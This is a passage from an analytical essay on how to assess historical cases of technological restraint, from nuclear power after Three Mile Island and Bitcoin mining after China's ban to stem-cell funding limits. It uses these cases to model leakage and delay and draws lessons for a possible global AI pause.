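CFCs come much closer. Manufacturers sold them profitably for refrigerators, spray cans and foam until governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and later to end it almost entirely. The forum post explains the agreement by the private value at stake, since there were few producers, CFCs made up a small part of their revenue, and a large company with a safer product could profit from a ban on CFCs. Heatmap News reports that the Reagan administration resisted action until companies such as DuPont stood to gain from selling replacements.

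A manufacturer's loss from such a ban is its profit on the old product minus its profit on the new one. If it earns $100 million a year from CFCs and would earn $90 million from a replacement, it loses only $10 million a year. If the manufacturer would instead earn $120 million because smaller competitors can't make the replacement, it gains $20 million a year.

The prospect of a ban, however, gave companies a reason to develop the replacements. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as regulation approached. Governments acted before manufacturers had proven substitutes for every use. The forum post credits Greenpeace with demonstrating an alternative, but the group's CFC-free refrigerator appeared in the early 1990s, after the protocol.

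The CFC ban is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can ban a useful and profitable product, but it is weak evidence about technologies that have no substitute. A commenter on the forum post asks for a stricter case, in which people gave up a very profitable technology even though no alternative offered at least 90 per cent of its value without most of the harm. CFCs don't qualify, because such an alternative existed, at least by the time the ban took full effect.

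The stricter claim is harder to refute, but it has less evidence behind it, because few technologies meet all its conditions and governments have seriously tried to ban only some of those. If three attempts all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence limit. After 30 failures, the limit would be about 10 per cent. The strength of the evidence from 150 years without a success therefore depends on how many attempts were made.

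### Judging value without looking at the outcome

If sceptics treat the abandonment of a technology as proof that it had little value, their claim becomes circular, because no case could count against it. People who compile cases of restraint make the opposite mistake when they assume that anyone who gave up a socially valuable technology must have been tempted by it.

A restriction can also reduce a technology's value. Korzekwa argues that opposition to geoengineering experiments prevented scientists from gathering the safety evidence that governments wanted. He similarly argues that nuclear power might have become cheaper if companies had built more plants. A researcher who finds that either technology has little value today may therefore mistake an effect of the restriction for its cause.

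It is better to estimate what the technology was worth just before the first restriction, using evidence that does not depend on how the case ended. Useful evidence includes investment, early cost estimates, sales in places without the restriction, and illegal sales. People spend large sums on illegal drugs, for example, so a company that could legally sell a new recreational drug would probably earn a great deal. By this measure, Grace's entry on recreational drugs is a stronger example than her entry on cloning of a restriction stopping a technology despite its private value.

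Edward Teller, the physicist who planned the 10-gigaton bombs, gave an early estimate of what geoengineering would cost. In 1997 he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that blocking 1 per cent of sunlight would cost $100 million to $1 billion a year, far less than cutting the use of fossil fuels. Governments therefore had access to a low estimate of the cost almost three decades ago, though that doesn't show that any of them believed it.

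## Technologies already in decline before they were restricted

A technology can lose buyers for years before anyone restricts it. A researcher who records only the restriction and the collapse that followed will attribute the whole decline to the restriction.

The effect of a restriction is the difference between two levels of uptake at the same date:

effect = uptake without the restriction − uptake with it.

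Once a technology is restricted, researchers can't observe what its uptake would have been without the restriction. In a before-and-after comparison, they estimate this from uptake just before the restriction, which is correct only if uptake would otherwise have stayed the same.

Suppose a factory sells 100 machines in year 1, 80 in year 2 and 60 in year 3. The government then restricts the machines, and the factory sells 10 in year 5. Sales were already falling by 20 a year, and at that rate would have reached 20 by year 5 without the restriction. The restriction therefore reduced year 5 sales by 10 machines, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of 60 − 10 = 50 to it.

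The earlier trend can also mislead, because sales might have levelled off, or buyers might have stayed away because they expected the restriction. It is therefore useful to compare sales with those in a place that had no restriction. If sales in a neighbouring country fell from 60 to 25 over the same two years, sales would probably have dropped by 35 anyway, and the effect of the restriction is 50 − 35 = 15 machines. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that sales in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the restriction in one did not affect the other.

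### Reactor orders before Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many writers date the decline of American nuclear power from this accident. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that costs soared for plants then under construction and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) claim that the accident halted the growth of the country's reactor fleet.

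The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a US government yearbook, gives the number of reactors that utilities ordered and cancelled each year.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
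| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |

US orders for nuclear reactors fell by 95 per cent between 1973 and 1978. In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. If they would have kept ordering at that rate without the accident, it prevented about three orders a year. Using the 1973 peak as the baseline instead would raise that estimate to 42 a year.

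Cancellations did become more likely after the accident. From 1974 to 1978, utilities cancelled 46 of the roughly 203 reactors they had on order without a full operating licence, or 23 per cent. In the next five years, they cancelled 54 of the 125 such reactors left at the end of 1978, or 43 per cent. The accident may have contributed to this increase, but interest rates rose sharply at the same time.

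The date of the stall also depends on what a researcher counts. Utilities had to wait years for a construction permit, and many of the last permits were for reactors they had ordered before the slump. Regulators issued 13 permits in 1978, two in 1979 and none afterwards, so a count of permits seems to show an abrupt stop at the time of the accident. The number of working reactors grew from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants already under way, so by that measure the stall began more than a decade after the accident.

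The earlier decline does not prove that orders would have stayed low. Montgomery and Quirk (1978) finished *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* fourteen months before the accident. They left open whether the slump was permanent or only a pause, since orders for large equipment tend to come in waves. Orders had already fallen from 29 in 1967 to 9 in 1969 and then recovered. The accident may have prevented another recovery, so it matters why orders had collapsed.

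### Electricity demand and interest rates

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researchers Koomey and Nathan Hultman put much of the blame on slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but growth slowed to about 3 per cent after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. A reactor at that time took roughly ten years to license and build. Over ten years, demand doubles at 7 per cent annual growth but rises by only about a third at 3 per cent.

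Utilities soon had too many power stations. They normally aim for a reserve margin, the capacity they have beyond peak demand, of 15 to 20 per cent. According to Koomey, the margin reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* cites a government report that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, because of their finances and lower forecasts of demand. Montgomery and Quirk found that orders for coal plants were also low in 1975 and 1976, as one would expect if utilities needed less new capacity.

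Interest rates peaked at about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. This especially hurt nuclear plants, because utilities had to borrow large sums years before they could sell any electricity. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent producers, who could build smaller plants.

Koomey concludes that these and other problems, including public distrust of the industry, together affected new orders more than the accident did. He accepts that we may never know exactly how much each contributed. The utilities didn't separate the causes in their explanations either. Power Magazine reports that a Virginia company cancelled two reactors, Surry 3 and 4, in 1977 after demand fell sharply. The company also cited labour problems, environmental opponents and tighter regulation.

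### Rules that came before the accident

Heninger and Korzekwa of AI Impacts blame regulation and public opposition, but their argument doesn't depend on the accident. Korzekwa dates the change to about 1970. Heninger reports in his case study that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. He considers rule changes during construction especially damaging.

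Many such changes came before 1979. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that regulators must consider all of a reactor's environmental effects. The next year, a trade magazine estimated that 48 plants had suffered delays since the ruling. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count of official guides on acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

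Montgomery and Quirk give this view some support. The cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 136 per cent between 1972 and 1976. They calculated that ordinary construction prices and interest rates alone would have raised it by about 60 per cent. For the years before 1970, they attributed most of the extra cost to bottlenecks, as manufacturers and licensing staff struggled to handle a surge in orders. They thought environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards mattered most after 1970.

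The size of this effect by the time orders collapsed is less clear. A 1974 government study put the cost of new safety and environmental features required between 1971 and 1973 at about $90 per kilowatt. Utilities expected plants ordered in 1973 to cost $583 per kilowatt on average, so the features made up about 15 per cent of the total. That figure leaves out the cost of delay, which was probably substantial. But opponents did not cause all of the delay. Even for uncontested applications, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about 9 months for those made in 1966 to 28 months for those made in 1970.

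Because the rules changed gradually, a researcher can choose almost any year as the start of the restriction. That choice can reverse the result of a before-and-after comparison.

| Event | Orders in the two calendar years before | Orders in the two calendar years after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant, 1964 | 6 | 27 |
| Calvert Cliffs ruling, 1971 | 23 | 80 |
| Oil crisis, 1973 | 59 | 32 |
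| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 6 | 0 |

Orders more than tripled in the first two rows, and Montgomery and Quirk offer better explanations for this than local protest and environmental reviews. In the mid-1960s, manufacturers sold reactors at low fixed prices, often at a loss. In the early 1970s, air-quality rules and rising coal prices made coal plants less attractive. Utilities also took years to find out what their reactors would really cost, so any harm from the 1971 ruling could have appeared at about the same time as the oil crisis.

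In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts essay on whether people could stop AI without a dramatic upheaval, Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no new American nuclear plants would be built until 2023. He attributes the halt to ever-tightening regulation. But by 1978 utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors, as anyone who followed the industry knew. The halt still supports his argument, since society carried on without new reactors, but it is weaker evidence that regulation alone can stop a thriving industry.

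Koomey's figures are enough to reject the Three Mile Island accident as the cause of the collapse in orders, but they are much less useful against the claim that regulation caused it. He points out that about 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979, so the accident can't have caused them. Earlier rules could have caused some of them, though. Heninger and Korzekwa have good evidence that regulation made reactors more expensive, but they don't show that utilities with far more capacity than they needed would have bought cheaper ones.

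Comparing regions within the United States could help separate the effects of regulation and demand, because federal safety rules applied everywhere while demand grew faster in some states than in others. If utilities in fast-growing states kept ordering reactors for longer, slow demand would be the better explanation. Koomey suggests a similar analysis of construction times. He also notes that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. This suggests that at least part of the cause was national, but it doesn't distinguish between regulation, interest rates and the slowdown in demand, which were all national to some extent.

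### Reactor costs in other countries

Costs in other countries are a better test of whether reactors were bound to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covered 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere. According to Pielke, South Korean reactors begun in 1997 cost about half as much per kilowatt as the country's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, although the most recent ones in the study cost slightly more than those begun in 1997.

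Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if builders finished it instantly and so paid no interest. If a builder spends at an even rate and pays 10 per cent interest a year, interest adds about 28 per cent to the cost of a 5-year project and about 87 per cent to that of a 12-year one. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the cost of delay. They also argued that the study's data were selective and that it did not address problems with the French figures. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

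Including interest would probably not make American costs look typical. Pielke gives construction times of 150 to 200 months for many American plants by the late 1970s, compared with 65 to 90 months for the standard French series, so adding interest would widen the cost gap.

Lovering and colleagues also found that American reactors under construction in 1979 and finished later had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of reactors finished before the accident. Pielke attributes this to rules imposed during construction. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and the later reactors had also been subject to more of the rules from the 1970s. Costs were also rising before the accident. Some builders avoided the worst delays and cost increases. St Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while Pielke's figure for the most expensive plants is nearly $11,000.

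South Korea shows that rising costs were not inevitable, though it differed from the United States in more than regulation. A single company owned and operated all of South Korea's reactors and built the same design repeatedly. American utilities bought dozens of designs from four main manufacturers, so builders had less chance to learn from earlier plants.

Comparing orders is harder than comparing costs. Energy Transition, a website about German energy policy, notes that France was the only Western European country that kept ordering many reactors well into the 1980s. West Germany had no accident like Three Mile Island, yet it started building its last reactor in 1982. This fits Koomey's view that reactors were in trouble for reasons beyond the accident. But Germans had heard about the accident and had their own anti-nuclear movement, so West Germany does not show what would have happened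 without either.

### Airships, supersonic airliners and nuclear aircraft

Airships, another entry on AI Impacts' list, were already in decline when the *Hindenburg*, a German airship filled with flammable hydrogen, caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. Most people associate the end of airships with that fire, and safety was the obvious reason for stopping. Britain had given up large airships after a crash in 1930. The US Navy had lost two in bad weather, in 1933 and 1935, and both contained helium, which does not burn.

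Aeroplanes were also improving quickly. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic, while the flying boats that began carrying passengers across it in 1939 took about a day. Without the fire, airships might have continued as a small luxury service for a few more years. People overestimate the fire's role in the decline of airships partly because accidents are memorable.

The American supersonic airliner is harder to classify. The US government began a programme to build it in 1963 and agreed to pay most of the development costs. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, to sonic booms and to possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Boeing did not continue with its own money, which suggests that the project's private value was low.

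Concorde, the British and French rival, gives some idea of how Boeing's larger aircraft would have done. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and fuel had become much more expensive after 1973. Boeing's aircraft would probably have lost money too. But the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, so Concorde's poor sales can't show how supersonic airliners would have done if they had been allowed to fly at supersonic speed between New York and Los Angeles.

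Nuclear-powered bombers were much further from success. The US military wanted an aircraft that could stay in the air for days without refuelling, and from 1946 it spent about $1 billion trying to develop one. Engineers ran jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground, and a bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. The crew's radiation shielding was extremely heavy. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 because a militarily useful aircraft still seemed remote.

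By then the United States had long-range missiles and could refuel ordinary bombers in flight. The Soviet Union also flew a reactor on a bomber and did not build a nuclear-powered fleet. Neither rival adopted the aircraft, and there is little reason to think that either would have done so if it had worried less about safety. Someone compiling cases of restraint might mistake this for one because a crash could have spread radioactive material.

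### Why drivers gave up early electric cars

Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, but petrol cars had overtaken them long before the 1920s. Maas included electric cars in his project and suggested that petrol cars won partly because drivers saw them as more masculine. One reader found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries, noting that the energy batteries could store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the two explanations overlapped. People saw electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need a hand crank to start, and companies might have invested more in batteries if more men had wanted electric cars.

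The improvement in batteries since 1990 shows that they could get better, but it doesn't show what drivers cared about in 1910. The electric starter, which Cadillac introduced in 1912 to replace the hand crank, doesn't settle the question either. It made petrol cars easier to use and less dependent on physical strength, so electric cars would be expected to lose customers under either explanation.

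Businesses are a better test of why drivers gave up electric vehicles, because they had less reason to care whether a vehicle seemed masculine. British dairies used electric milk floats for decades after most private drivers had switched to petrol. Milk rounds were short and slow, with many stops, so limited range hardly mattered. This suggests range was the main problem for other drivers, though image may have influenced some.

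Recording only one motive for each case hides this uncertainty. If the entry is "culture", readers will think that people rejected a good technology for social reasons, and if it is "batteries", they will think that social attitudes made no difference. Compilers would do better to record each suggested cause separately and judge whether the technology would still have declined without it. Electric cars would probably have declined even if nobody had thought them feminine, but they would probably have declined much less if they could have travelled as far as petrol cars. Neither explanation makes them a case of restraint, because drivers preferred petrol cars.

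### When restriction keeps a technology immature

A technology that looks like a failure may have needed more time. Many products become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, with the cost falling by a roughly constant share each time total production doubles. If this share is *L*, and total production grows from *N₀* to *N*, the cost changes from *C₀* to

*C* = *C₀* × (1 − *L*)^(log₂(*N* / *N₀*)).

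Suppose the tenth plant of a new type produces electricity at $100 per unit, *L* is 20 per cent, and a rival source costs $60. The new technology's cost will fall to $80 after 20 plants, $64 after 40 and about $51 after 80. If a government stops construction after 20 plants, its cost will stay at $80, and people may later conclude that the technology was always too expensive. Korzekwa notes that solar and wind power did become cheaper in roughly this way. He thinks nuclear power missed this progress because companies built fewer plants and tried fewer small experiments with new designs.

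But a lack of construction can't explain why American reactors became more expensive in the 1970s. Capacity grew from 7 million kilowatts in 1970 to 52 million in 1980, almost three doublings. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, costs should have fallen by nearly half, but they rose steeply. Stricter rules, more complex designs or the variety of reactor types must have outweighed whatever builders learned.

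Korzekwa's argument fits later decades better. Construction of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013 and cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government report that blamed the overruns partly on a workforce left inexperienced by a thirty-year gap in construction, and found that the second reactor cost less than the first. But the gap would have left Vogtle short of experienced workers even if utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand slowed.

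Researchers can sometimes tell a doomed technology from an immature one by looking for countries that kept developing it. South Korea's falling costs are good evidence that reactors could have become cheaper, although they don't show that American utilities would have achieved the same. Rigid passenger airships offer no such comparison because every country gave them up. Concorde is a limited comparison for the American supersonic airliner because it flew under some of the same restrictions the American plane would have faced. In cases like these, anyone compiling cases should give a range for the effect of the restriction. For the American airliner, the range would run from close to zero, since Boeing might have sold very few, to the loss of decades of supersonic flights that became cheaper with experience.

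## Work that moved elsewhere instead of stopping

A technology can stall in one country and continue in another. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s while South Korea was starting to build them, so nuclear power stalled in the United States but not in South Korea. A restriction that reduces work in the place where it applies can have four outcomes, but someone who looks only at that place sees the same decline in all four.

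| Outcome | What happens to the work | What happens to the technology worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | It ends, and nobody takes it up | It never arrives, or stays at the level it had reached |
| Delayed | It shrinks or pauses, then continues | It arrives later |
| Moved | Another country or organisation does it | It arrives at about the same time, in different hands |
| Hidden | It continues in secret | It may arrive without outsiders knowing |

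Moving and hiding are both forms of *relocation*. One restriction can have several of these outcomes at once, so anyone compiling case studies needs to estimate how much of the work had each outcome.

### Leakage and delay

The *leakage rate* is the increase in work elsewhere divided by the decrease where the restriction applies. Suppose the world does 200 units of work a year on a technology, 100 of them in one country. That country restricts the work and does 60 fewer units a year, and other countries respond by doing 45 more. The leakage rate is 45 / 60 = 75 per cent, and the world does 15 fewer units a year.

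In the simplest model of progress, the technology arrives once the world has done a fixed total amount of work. If *D* is the yearly decrease under the restriction, *L* the leakage rate, *T* the number of years the restriction lasts and *W* the world's normal yearly work, then

delay = *T* × *D* × (1 − *L*) / *W*.

Five years of restriction reduce the world's total work by 5 × 15 = 75 units, or 0.375 years of normal work, so the technology arrives about four and a half months late. Even without leakage, the delay would be only 18 months, because the other countries would still do 100 units of work a year and the restricting country 40.

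This assumes that moved work is as productive as the work it replaces. It may be less productive, because know-how that nobody wrote down is lost when a team breaks up. If a unit of moved work yields two-thirds as much progress, the 45 added units are worth only 30, and the delay doubles to nine months. If scientists also have to rediscover things that originally took 50 units of work, they need another three months. But the new hosts might have cheaper electricity or looser rules. If they got a third more progress out of each unit, there would be no delay.

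Other countries might have expanded even without the restriction. If they would have added 20 of the 45 units anyway, only 25 are leakage and the leakage rate is 42 per cent. The world would then do 35 fewer units a year than the 220 it would have done without the restriction, a delay of about nine and a half months.

The model treats all work as interchangeable, which it rarely is. Closing the only laboratory with a working method will set a field back further than closing one of ten that use it.

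### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use computers to guess at the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. The network's total computing power is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. The software issues coins at a nearly fixed rate, so when some miners leave, the rest earn more. This gives miners elsewhere an unusually direct incentive to replace the lost computing power.

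China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. It had hosted more mining than any other country, but its share had been falling for at least a year before the ban, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. By April 2021, China hosted a little under half of the world's bitcoin mining.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that after the ban, total computing power fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had risen to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. The centre estimated each country's share from location data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power.

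| Reported share of computing power | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |

The figure of zero for China is probably wrong. In September, Chinese miners reappeared in the data with 30 EH/s, or 22 per cent of the world total, and the centre doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many miners had continued operating and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. The data also put 3 per cent of mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, though the centre knows of no significant mining in either country. Some of the mining that appeared to move abroad in the summer of 2021 had therefore probably stayed in China.

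A before-and-after comparison puts leakage, including hidden mining, at almost 100 per cent within six months, assuming total computing power would otherwise have stayed at its pre-ban level. But the total had been growing for years, so the true rate by then was probably lower.

It is also hard to tell how much of the American growth was work arriving from China. Computing power in the United States rose by 66 per cent between August 2021 and January 2022, but it had already risen by 66 per cent between January and June 2021. Only the jump from 26 to 43 EH/s between June and August 2021 was clearly faster than the earlier trend.

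A government that mainly wanted to protect its own electricity supply could call this ban a partial success, because much of the mining left. But the ban may have been worse for the world's climate than no ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that it increased bitcoin's environmental footprint. Miners in China had used a lot of hydropower, which they couldn't take with them.

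### American limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually involves destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory). Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines. The federal government had not awarded grants for this research before, so the policy was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had expected from the previous administration.

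*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields had taken off after American breakthroughs in 1998, but the government had not restricted RNA interference. Comparing the two helped the researchers account for the general spread of science to other countries.

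American follow-on work was 51 per cent lower than this comparison predicted in 2001, and 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 per cent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The top 25 universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not afterwards. The work had apparently moved to universities with other funding and to partnerships with laboratories abroad.

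Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015) that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as for RNA interference and slightly higher than for other stem cells.

Researchers found that work on human embryonic stem cells had changed location. State governments provided $250 million for it in 2007, and publications rose sharply in states that had started funding it early but fell in states that never did. Countries with permissive rules produced 54 per cent of the papers on these cells, compared with 37 per cent of those on RNA interference.

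These results can be reconciled. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so even a severe drop from 2001 to 2003 would hardly affect a share calculated over twelve years. Vakili and colleagues also credited a joint paper to every country involved, so work done mostly abroad could count as American. This counting method can't explain the whole difference, because Furman and colleagues found a similar decline when they counted every paper with an American address. The United States most likely lost about three years of normal growth while the field was still tiny, then largely caught up.

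Neither study estimates how long the policy delayed the field worldwide. Furman and colleagues found no significant difference between worldwide follow-on work on embryonic stem cells and on RNA interference. This result is consistent with a high leakage rate, but also with a modest loss that their method could not detect.

The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the limits had increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and philanthropists, which would mean a leakage rate above 100 per cent. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them an opening. But showing that the limits increased total funding would require establishing what all these funders would have spent without the limits.

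### Hoechst's insulin plant

In the 1980s the German chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria in Frankfurt. It had once expected full production by the mid-1980s, according to Williams in *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany*. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* recounts that the Green party joined the state government of Hesse in 1985 and blocked the building permits for a time. Officials later approved the project's second stage, then delayed it after several hundred citizens protested.

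In November 1989 a court ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the court's reasoning that nobody could build or run such plants until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology, so the obstacle was as much a missing law as a ban. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reported the plant's final approval in June 1994. Hoechst's human insulin received its European licence in February 1997, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Background Information on the Procedure* (2005).

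Hoechst was about a decade late with genetically engineered human insulin, which the American company Eli Lilly had been selling since 1982. German patients could get it too. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, reports that Germany had authorised 176 genetically engineered drug preparations by early 1993. About 60 of these were for insulin, because each strength and form had its own entry. Foreign companies supplied most of these products, and German companies sold or made others under licence. Listing genetically engineered insulin as a technology that Germany had given up would therefore confuse production with use.

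It is less clear how much research left Germany because of the opposition. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, reports that Bayer and Hoechst shifted some production to Japan, the United States and France. The Scientist's *New Biotech Lab to Give BASF US Presence* calls BASF's $100 million laboratory in Massachusetts part of an exodus, but notes that the company was also looking for new markets.

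Dolata suggests that these moves may have been ordinary strategy for multinationals that were expanding abroad anyway. He adds that large, established companies in the United States and Japan were also slow to take up genetic engineering. Only work that would otherwise have stayed in Germany counts as leakage, and nobody seems to have measured it.

*From Streets to Suites* compares companies within Germany to explain why some with pioneering knowledge fell behind less distinguished rivals. It suggests that the protests affected decisions inside some companies. Because all the companies were in the same country, the comparison can show that protest hurt some more than others, but not how much the whole industry lost.

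### Face search at Google and Clearview AI

Work can also move between organisations in the same country. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built facial recognition technology but had withheld it because people could misuse it. By early 2020 the American start-up Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs from social media and other websites, and was selling police forces a service that could identify a stranger from a single picture.

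A list of restraint by companies can fairly include Google's decision to withhold face search, since Google could apparently have built it. But it would be false to say that nobody pursued face search, because Clearview built it. Clearview did not need Google's engineers or software, because by the late 2010s researchers had published much better methods of image recognition that a small company could afford to use.

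Google's decision not to add face search to its search engine in 2011 probably still delayed widespread use of the technology. If Google had added it, billions of people could have used face search years before Clearview offered it to the police. We can't tell how long the delay was without knowing whether another large company would have released a similar product.

### Soviet biological weapons

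Korzekwa notes that governments and companies will do things most people consider unethical if they think they can keep them secret. His best example is the Soviet Union's research on biological weapons. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons, then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

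The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme after 1969, but the world's total work on these weapons may have grown. Someone compiling cases in 1975 could still reasonably have listed them as a technology that both superpowers had given up.

Hidden work can reverse a result. Suppose that 20 of the 60 units the country in the first example seemed to cut had continued in secret. With the 45 units added abroad, the relocated work comes to 65 units. The leakage rate is then 108 per cent, and the world does 5 units more each year than it did before the restriction.

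The Soviet programme had begun decades before the convention, and new genetic methods gave military scientists their own reasons to enlarge it, so the history does not show that the convention caused the expansion. Hidden work is likely to be less productive, because its scientists can't publish freely or consult foreign colleagues.

Secrecy can also make an abandoned technology look active. Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons years before 2003, when the American and British governments said it still had them.

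### Why places that receive the work make poor comparisons

Difference in differences assumes that the restriction has no effect on the place used for comparison, which is wrong if work moves there.

In the first example, work fell by 60 units in the restricting country and rose by 45 in the others. A researcher who uses the other countries as the comparison will calculate an effect of 60 + 45 = 105 units. That is 75 per cent more than the country really cut, and seven times the world's loss of 15 units. In general, this comparison gives *D* × (1 + *L*), while the world's loss is *D* × (1 − *L*). As more work moves abroad, the restriction therefore seems more effective while reducing the world's total by less. Advocates of restraint could use the inflated figure to argue that restrictions work, and opponents could use it to argue that they badly damage a national industry.

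A comparison of German and American biotechnology after 1988 could count BASF's Massachusetts laboratory twice, once as a loss to Germany and once as a gain to the United States. The stem-cell estimates have a similar weakness because Furman and colleagues compared American with foreign work in the same field. If the policy raised foreign output by 20 per cent, the 59 per cent shortfall in 2002 and 2003 would mean that American output fell by about 51 per cent.

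Scientists can also move between fields. Furman and colleagues rejected other stem-cell research as their main comparison because scientists could easily switch into it from embryonic work. Such switching should make the decline in embryonic work look larger. But when they tried the comparison as a check, the decline looked smaller and was significant only in 2002 and 2003. Perhaps the controversy discouraged all American stem-cell research. RNA interference was a better comparison because its techniques were so different from those used in embryonic stem-cell research that laboratories rarely worked on both.

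To find out what the world lost, researchers need a world total and an estimate of what that total would otherwise have been. Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from public records, even if miners hide their location, but most technologies have no comparable record.

### Restrictions that cover the whole world

Most of these restrictions were regional. In the discussion on Hanson's blog, the reader who pointed out that a global AI pause would have no outside adopter asked what evidence could then outweigh the regional record. Part of the answer is that the regional record understates how much delay a global restriction could cause. If every country in the first example cut its work by 60 per cent for five years, the world would lose 600 units, and the technology would arrive three years late instead of four and a half months late.

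Leakage from a single country is also a poor guide to an agreement that covers most of the world. Suppose the members do 180 of the 200 units of work and cut 108 of them. The outsiders do the other 20 and can at most triple their work, which would add 40 units. If they do, the leakage rate is 37 per cent, and five years of restriction delay the technology by about 20 months. Using the 75 per cent rate from the first example would give only eight months. How much outsiders could add depends on the technology, and for AI it would depend on who had the chips, electricity and staff.

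Regional cases can still help us judge whether a global agreement would hold. A high leakage rate means others wanted the work enough to take it over, and they would probably be the hardest to persuade to join. Members can also cheat, as the Soviet Union did.

Governments have sometimes discovered treaty violations in time to stop them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a refrigerant banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists could detect illegal production without visiting a factory. The Soviet programme left no such trace unless something leaked.

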